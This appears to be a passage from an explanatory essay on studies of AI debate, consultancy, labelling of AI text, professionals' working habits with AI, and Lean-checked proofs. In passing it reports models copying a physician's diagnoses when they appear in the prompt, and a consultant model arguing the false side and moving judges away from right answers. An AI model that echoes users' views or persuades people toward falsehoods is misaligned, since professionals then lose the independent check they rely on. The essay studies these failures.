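The improvement with debate was statistically significant, unlike the small fall with consultancy. But 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. These results are reasonable evidence that debate moved people toward the truth, but only weak evidence that they ended up well informed.

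Pooling several judges' votes helped somewhat more, raising accuracy after the debate to 62.5% when each vote counted equally and 65.3% when confident votes counted for more. Letting judges discuss the question did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

### When a single adviser is better

In an earlier experiment on COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about 11 minutes each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

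Most of debate's advantage came from the judges with mainstream views. Their results, recalculated here from the paper's figures, show what changed:

| Judges with mainstream views | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer | 87% | 64% |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 43% | 42% |

Debate helped these judges keep their right answers without making it harder to correct their wrong ones, as a safeguard should. Among sceptics, the difference between the formats was small enough to be due to chance.

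Consultancy did most of its damage when a wrong consultant opposed a judge who was right. Across both groups, only 49.3% of those judges kept their answer. But a right consultant persuaded 74.7% of the judges who had been wrong, far more than debate did. Overall, judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those where it argued for the false side. If the consultant is right with probability *p*, consultancy matches debate's 70% when:

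0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*) = 0.70, so *p* ≈ 0.70

An adviser that is right more than about 70% of the time would therefore have served these judges better than a debate, provided they treated it the same way. The dermatology assistant was right in 87.5% of decisions. Debate looks most useful when nobody knows how accurate the model is, or when someone may have told it which side to take.

A debate can also make a settled question seem open, because it presents a competent case for each side. The tobacco industry wanted to give doctors roughly this impression. About 13% of the mainstream judges who started with the right answer gave it up after a debate.

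Carro and colleagues review other debate experiments, which had mixed results. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge. Without a hidden text, it did not consistently beat letting judges answer on their own. One explanation is that debate helps by supplying information the judge lacks. A cardiologist who has time to read the trial that two models are arguing about may therefore gain less from their debate.

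The judges in both experiments were mostly not specialists. An opposing model might help a specialist mainly by doing some of the checking. If one model makes 20 claims for a drug and another flags the third claim as misreporting a trial, a cardiologist knows to look that one up first, though a false objection gives her one more claim to check.

### Labels on AI-written text

Telling readers that an AI wrote a message seems to do little to change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

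The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, on how accurate they thought the message was or on whether they intended to share it. The result was similar for people who already knew more about the policy.

The label "expert AI model" sounds like an endorsement, and a plainer one might have reduced persuasion more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert.

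A label that worked in this way would still be a poor safeguard. It would appear on true and false messages alike, so it would not help the reader tell them apart (its likelihood ratio would be about 1). She would reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. Even that protection is doubtful for physicians, because the supposed source of wrong advice made little difference to them in the experiment Sánchez cites.

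Labels would be more useful if they differed between good and bad answers. The traffic-light ratings in the follow-up trial of AI-trained physicians did, because each recommendation had its own rating. A label could also disclose the prompt. A pharmacologist who read "The author asked for the strongest case for this drug" would have a reason to look for what the text leaves out. Similarly, participants in the stick game discounted weak evidence from a contestant whose aim they knew. None of these labelling experiments tested disclosing the prompt.

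### Working practices

Employers and researchers recommend several habits to people who use AI at work, but the evidence behind them is uneven.

| Practice | Tested on professionals? |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own answer first | Yes, in a randomised trial of 70 physicians, but without deliberately wrong advice |
| Checking claims outside the chat | Recommended, but not tested as a separate practice |
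| Using a second model as critic | Partly, in a trial of 72 physicians that combined it with another aid |

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the first practice. One group of physicians saw the diagnoses of a customised GPT-4 before writing their own. The other group wrote theirs first, pasted them into the chat and received the model's analysis with a comparison of the two. The group that saw the model's answer first scored 85% on average and the group that wrote first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group that wrote first had scored 75% before consulting the model.

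On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first. This is unsurprising, because the model alone scored at least as well as either group, so deferring to it usually helped. A trial with such good advice can show that answering first does little harm overall, but not how well it protects physicians when the model is wrong. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, physicians who answered first seemed to defer less, though the evidence was weak.

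Forming an independent opinion does not fully protect experts from wrong AI advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been right. The AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. Experts relied on it more when they were short of time, and less if they were more experienced.

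Writing down a first answer has another benefit, which is that it lets a specialist measure how much the AI moves her. For numerical estimates, psychologists use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and a study in which family doctors gave an AI's cancer risk estimates a weight of about 0.54. If the pathologist later learns the true percentages, she can also work out whether she moves further toward the AI's estimate when it is right, but both calculations require her first estimate.

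But she should keep that first answer out of the prompt, because the model may copy it. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's opinion. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt included them and 3% of the time when it did not. Lopez and colleagues found similar copying in newer models.

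Checking a claim outside the chat is sensible because guidelines and calculations do not depend on the model that made it. Walsh recommends such checks based on the consultant study, which did not test them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* also suggests external verification and independent first judgments, but only as hypotheses. In the Pakistan trial, access to ordinary references did not make up for faulty advice. A rule such as "look up every dose before prescribing" would probably work better than general encouragement to verify, because it specifies in advance what to check.

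Walsh also recommends having separate "judge agents" criticise a model's output. The best evidence that this helps comes from the traffic-light trial, in which other models produced the ratings.

But a second model can share the first one's mistakes or make new ones. Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates. Reading them raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The researchers then had panels of seven models discuss each debate. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed models from different developers, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of copies of one model. In the uniform panels, a model in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may account for some of their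 improvement.

The critic should therefore probably be a different model, and it is safer to ask it for specific faults than for a verdict. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second opinions in medicine, warns that a plausible second opinion can move a physician in the wrong direction. If the critic wrongly objects to a specific claim, she can check the guideline in a few minutes, but a wrong overall verdict may lead her to miss the right diagnosis.

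### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check some arguments without relying on anyone's impression of them. In the proof assistant Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so good prose and a confident tone don't affect the result. Mathematicians need this because, as Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out, none of them can personally verify every result they use.

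Such checking can catch errors in AI mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted the manuscripts, which concerned 372 problems, on October 6 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

A referee who finds the overall strategy convincing can easily miss a single wrong sign. A complete Lean proof could not contain such an error, because the step would fail Lean's check. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the roughly 400 other manuscripts without code, since people had hardly begun to read them.

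With Lean, people don't have to be persuaded that each step of a proof is valid, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what the author says. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and any *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it would pass.

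A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. The code may also prove less than the paper does. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Still, a mathematician who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result, and she would then be relying on a cue again.

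The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 shows how well the division of labour can work. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
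- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

One of those checkers processed the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

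Checking the statement is harder when it depends on many new definitions. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Until someone checks them, readers have to trust either the library's developers or the indirect evidence that the proof compiled.

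The checking software can have faults too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in this software, including in the kernel, and links to two reports on kernel bugs from August 2026. Lean has since added four more kernels. One has a formal proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself but not in the compiler that builds it. Mathematicians therefore still rely on trust, but they trust a handful of programs that many people test instead of a new argument each time.

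### Claims that need new data

No program can check the claim that a drug prolongs life the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. Suppose an AI system generates an argument that a drug cuts the risk of death over five years from 10% to 8%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 3,200 patients in each group and take at least five years. A cardiologist has to decide what to prescribe long before then, so she has to judge the argument itself, which a mathematician with a checked proof doesn't need to do.

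Even modest findings need to be tested with new participants. Everett and colleagues found that physicians made better decisions when they saw the model's answer first, but this was a secondary outcome, with a *p*-value of 0.026. Rerunning the calculation could confirm the *p*-value, but only another trial could show whether the advantage holds for other physicians. Recruiting the original 70 physicians took almost six weeks.

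OpenAI's sign error lasted a day, but wrong findings can stand long enough to be widely cited. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 paper that reported large benefits for students. Other authors had cited the paper hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it over concerns that its findings were unreliable.

Software can still check parts of an empirical argument. It can recompute averages from the data, compare the reported outcomes with the ones the researchers registered in advance, and confirm that a quotation appears in the cited guideline. These checks would catch a misplaced decimal or a switched outcome, but not a fabricated trial with a consistent set of invented patient records.
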